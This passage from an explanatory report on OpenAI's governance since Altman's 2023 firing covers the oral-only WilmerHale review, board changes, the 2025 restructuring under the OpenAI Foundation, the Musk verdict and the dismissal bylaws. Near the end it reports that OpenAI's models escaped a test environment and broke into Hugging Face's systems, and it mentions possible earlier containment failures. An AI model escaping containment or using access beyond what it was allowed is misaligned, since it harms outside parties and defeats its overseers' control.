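They also said that in six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They were well placed to judge this, and their impression is some evidence about his behaviour after November 2023. It is poor evidence about the years before, because a chief executive who has just got his job back after being fired for lack of candour has a strong reason to be candid with the next board.

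Finally, they regretted that Toner kept returning to issues that the review had "thoroughly examined". The review may have done so, but the summary does not mention the startup fund, the test in India or what Altman told one director about another, so outsiders could not tell which issues they meant or what WilmerHale had concluded about them. Mowshowitz responded to the review by asking to see the report.

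### The missing report

WilmerHale may never have written a report on its review of 30,000 documents. Farrow said in 2026 that he and Marantz had confirmed that the firm gave its conclusions only in oral briefings, and that OpenAI's announcement was the only account released. OODALoop had written in March 2024 that the lawyers "submitted their report", but OpenAI's own wording that year is consistent with Farrow's account. The company referred to WilmerHale's "findings" and to a "record", and said that the firm had "briefed the Special Committee several times", but it did not mention a written report.

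Farrow found this extraordinary and said that many legal experts and many people at OpenAI did too. He compared it with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. Those are demanding comparisons, since both were listed companies brought down by accounting fraud. Companies also have an ordinary legal reason to keep conclusions out of writing, because an opponent in a lawsuit may try to obtain them. Musk had first sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, eight days before the review closed. That might explain the decision, but it is a reason to protect the company, and OpenAI had promised the review to restore trust in the company.

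Because the report was oral, it also matters who heard it. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had received the briefing. Altman said he believed "it was given to everyone who joined the board after". A person with direct knowledge told Farrow and Marantz that this was a lie. Farrow thought it was untrue, but said Altman might have been misinformed.

The evidence favours Farrow's source, but not conclusively, because the source is anonymous. Altman said only that he believed the briefing had happened, and he was the subject of the review, with no obvious first-hand knowledge of who had heard its results. Farrow also said that some board members were already complaining that the briefing "should have happened", which they would be unlikely to do if they had received it.

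Summers left the board in November 2025, after Congress released his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Fortune, 2025). If he and Taylor, the two committee members, were the only directors who heard WilmerHale's conclusions directly from its lawyers, his departure left Taylor as the only one still on the board.

Farrow pointed out that this could become a legal problem if OpenAI sells shares to the public. Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets shareholders demand a company's records, and they might use it to ask for the material behind the review. They would have less to ask for if the lawyers never wrote their conclusions down. More generally, Farrow suggested a stricter legal requirement to keep written public records of such internal investigations.

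On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest between OpenAI and his private investments. Comer cited press reports that the directors who removed Altman had known too little about those investments to judge how he might profit from OpenAI's deals. He asked for a briefing, OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies and related documents going back to 2015, all by 22 May. He did not ask what WilmerHale had found, although the firm had examined the issues raised with the prior board, and the directors had themselves pursued the issue of Altman's ownership of the startup fund.

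## Changes to OpenAI's board and corporate structure

Altman told Heath that OpenAI's governance structure "had a problem" but did not say what it was. In November 2023, the directors who fired him thought they could not oversee him, while investors and most of the staff thought the board could wreck the company over a weekend. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the firing a minute before the public did, according to an Axios report relayed by Fortune (2023). "Surprises are bad," Nadella told Bloomberg three days later, and he asked for changes in governance. It is hard to address both complaints because rules that protect a company from a sudden dismissal also protect its chief executive.

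### Altman's return to the board

Altman told Heath that a board seat was not his area of focus and that he had a "mountain of very difficult, important, and urgent work" to do. BGR noted at the time that he never denied wanting a seat, and his answer left open whether he would return to the board. He rejoined it on 8 March 2024, 100 days after the interview.

In January 2024, Altman said that his priority was to put a full board in place and that examining the company's structure could wait, Fortune (2024) reported. Three new directors joined the board with him in March: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. None was known for work on AI safety, the expertise the previous board had been trying to add when it deadlocked.

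The same day, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, and more board committees, including one on mission and strategy. These measures address the prior board's complaint much more than the investors'. The prior directors might have learned of the startup fund sooner with a stronger policy and a hotline. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the conflict-of-interest policy by September 2026, so it is hard to judge how much the policy changed.

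Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining ties between the two companies. This left the investor with the most to lose from another surprise like Altman's firing without a representative at board meetings.

### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

Altman had also told Heath that the structure was a question for the board. He was a director himself by the time the board took it up.

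In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit would instead have pursued charitable work in fields such as health care and education. This would have solved the investors' problem, because the nonprofit's directors would have had no further say over Altman's job.

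State law was an obstacle to OpenAI's conversion. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings had opened a review in October 2024, when news of the conversion first came out, and she worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Critics also organised against the plan. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it, and that ending the nonprofit's control would threaten that purpose. OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep the nonprofit strong as well. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*, reported that after Musk tried to buy OpenAI in February 2025, the company considered giving the nonprofit's board special voting rights to defend against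 a hostile takeover.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to "serious deliberation", consultation with civic leaders and engagement with the two attorneys general. Jennings's office said the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The accounts are compatible, but the board never had sole say over the structure. It was reversing a plan only five months old, and two officials with the power to challenge that plan were unhappy with it.

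Altman said it would "maybe be easier" for OpenAI to raise money as a "fully normal company", but that the revised plan was "well over the bar of what we need" (Fortune (2025)).

The critics thought it still conceded too much. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the existing company's operating agreement required directors to advance the mission above all else. Directors of a public benefit corporation have no such primary duty unless its founding certificate adds one. Without such a provision, directors could lawfully trade off the mission against profit, even if the nonprofit chose all of them.

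### The settlement of October 2025

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, 23 months after the interview. Altman was right that this was "not a one-week question". The terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in Delaware's matching statement. The most important are these:

- The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of share, Class N. It carries the sole power to appoint directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the power to remove them.
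- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair observes the company's board but cannot be a member. Within a year, a second Foundation director must also stay off it.
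- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights.

The second term resolves the critics' objection only for safety decisions, so its effect depends largely on what counts as one. Bracy and her fellow campaigner Orson Aguilar noted in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the company's articles don't define the phrase. They also reported that the California attorney general had confirmed a continuing investigation into OpenAI.

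In Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its co-founders of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, so they did not decide whether OpenAI's turn to profit was lawful. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The time limit for suing was three years, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

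The jurors stopped at the first question on the form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. None of the claims concerned whether Altman had misled the prior board, though the trial produced much of the evidence on that question. DW reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

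### Who controls OpenAI now

When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's stake was then worth about $130 billion. Not For Private Gain valued it at close to $200 billion in September 2026, and Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) still gave the stake as 26% in November. At the $852 billion valuation OpenAI had in May, 26% would be worth about $220 billion, so either the $200 billion estimate is rough or new shares have slightly diluted the stake. The Foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

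The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's directors through its Class N shares.

The two boards have largely the same members. Taylor chairs both, and Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi sit on both. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to the two boards. Both banks are OpenAI customers. In 2023 Altman and Brockman had wanted D'Angelo off the board partly because he was a customer, so they seem to have become less concerned about this conflict of interest.

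Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021 and joined the board in September 2026. According to these announcements, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom are also voting members of the company's board.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, since two boards with different members could issue contradictory instructions. But the overlap also means that most Foundation directors supervise decisions they helped make. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with seats on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

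Christiano's appointment a few weeks before the deadline gave the Foundation a second director outside the company's board, which met Delaware's requirement of two. California's text calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair, which could mean someone already serving in 2025. If so, appointing a newcomer does not strictly satisfy the text, though Christiano serves its purpose at least as well. He is one of four safety experts the prior board had considered in 2023. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

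### Firing the chief executive, then and now

In November 2023, the bylaws of OpenAI's nonprofit let directors remove one another at any time, with or without cause, and let a majority of the board act without notice, according to AIPressRoom's *How OpenAI’s Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power*, a repost of a WIRED article. The board had six members, so a majority required four votes, the number cast to fire Altman.

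OpenAI's October 2025 bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of its non-employee directors to dismiss Altman, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which summarised an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and Musk's expert witness. Shopifreaks presented the change as making Altman harder to fire, but the effect depends on the number of those directors. In May 2026 there were six with votes, and two-thirds of six is four, the same as a simple majority. Vélez and Vince have since joined, bringing the number to eight, so a dismissal now takes six votes where a simple majority would take five, and three outside directors loyal to Altman can block it.

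The rule also bars Altman and anyone who works for him from voting. In 2023, three of the six directors (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) were employees. If the 2025 rule had applied then, only Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo would have had a vote, and any two of them could have fired Altman without Sutskever's support.

The Foundation's board can also replace the company's directors at any time, and the new directors could then dismiss Altman. The California memorandum does not specify the vote needed to replace directors. If a simple majority is enough, Kolter, Christiano and four others could do it.

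The board still has the legal power to fire Altman, though in a somewhat more awkward form. But the prior board also had ample legal power, and it lasted only five days after firing him. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," Altman had told Bloomberg in June 2023. After he came back, the philosopher Toby Ord replied, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad" (Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*). The staff revolt and Microsoft's offer of jobs defeated the directors, and nothing in the 2025 documents prevents that from happening again. A failed dismissal would also do more financial damage now, because the company is worth far more and much of the Foundation's own wealth is in its shares. If OpenAI lists on the stock market, which it may attempt in 2027, any quarrel would show up in its daily share price.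 Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw "little chance of another dramatic termination".

### Whose problem did OpenAI fix?

OpenAI's first plan addressed the investors' problem. The strongest protections against the prior board's problem exist largely because two attorneys general insisted on them.

Investors now own ordinary shares with no cap on profits, and the boards have gained two bank chiefs, but investors still cannot choose the directors. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) quotes Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, who thinks the Foundation's directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". Fried cites as a warning the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever. In 2021 they refused to renew an Israeli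 licence, and Unilever lost billions in market value in the months that followed. On Fried's account, investors' protection from another November 2023 depends on who sits on the board. He concedes that OpenAI's present directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy", but he says a structure has to work with less congenial successors.

The best evidence of progress on the prior board's problem is Kolter's testimony at the trial. He said that his committee had formally asked for model delays twice, had caused other delays by requesting more data, and had met no pushback. In October 2025, the consumer advocate Robert Weissman had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Kolter's testimony weakens that objection, but he did not give enough detail to show how serious the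 disagreements were.

The committee still depends on what the company tells it, much as Toner and McCauley did. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain could not tell whether the committee knew of earlier containment failures, and found no public sign that the committee's part-time members had any staff of their own. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than his critics think.

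The other part of the prior board's complaint concerned conflicts of interest, about which the company has disclosed very little. In May 2026, the House Oversight Committee requested a briefing that would cover an audit committee the new board had reportedly created to review conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. Comer's letter cited press reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had personally invested $375 million. The deal would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold. The letter also cited a disclosure at the trial that Brockman holds stakes in two startups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund.

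Altman apparently made the Helion proposal openly enough for employees to have a Slack channel about it, so the complaint is not a lack of disclosure, as it was with the startup fund. But some employees reportedly stayed out of the channel because they worried that what they wrote might end up in court.
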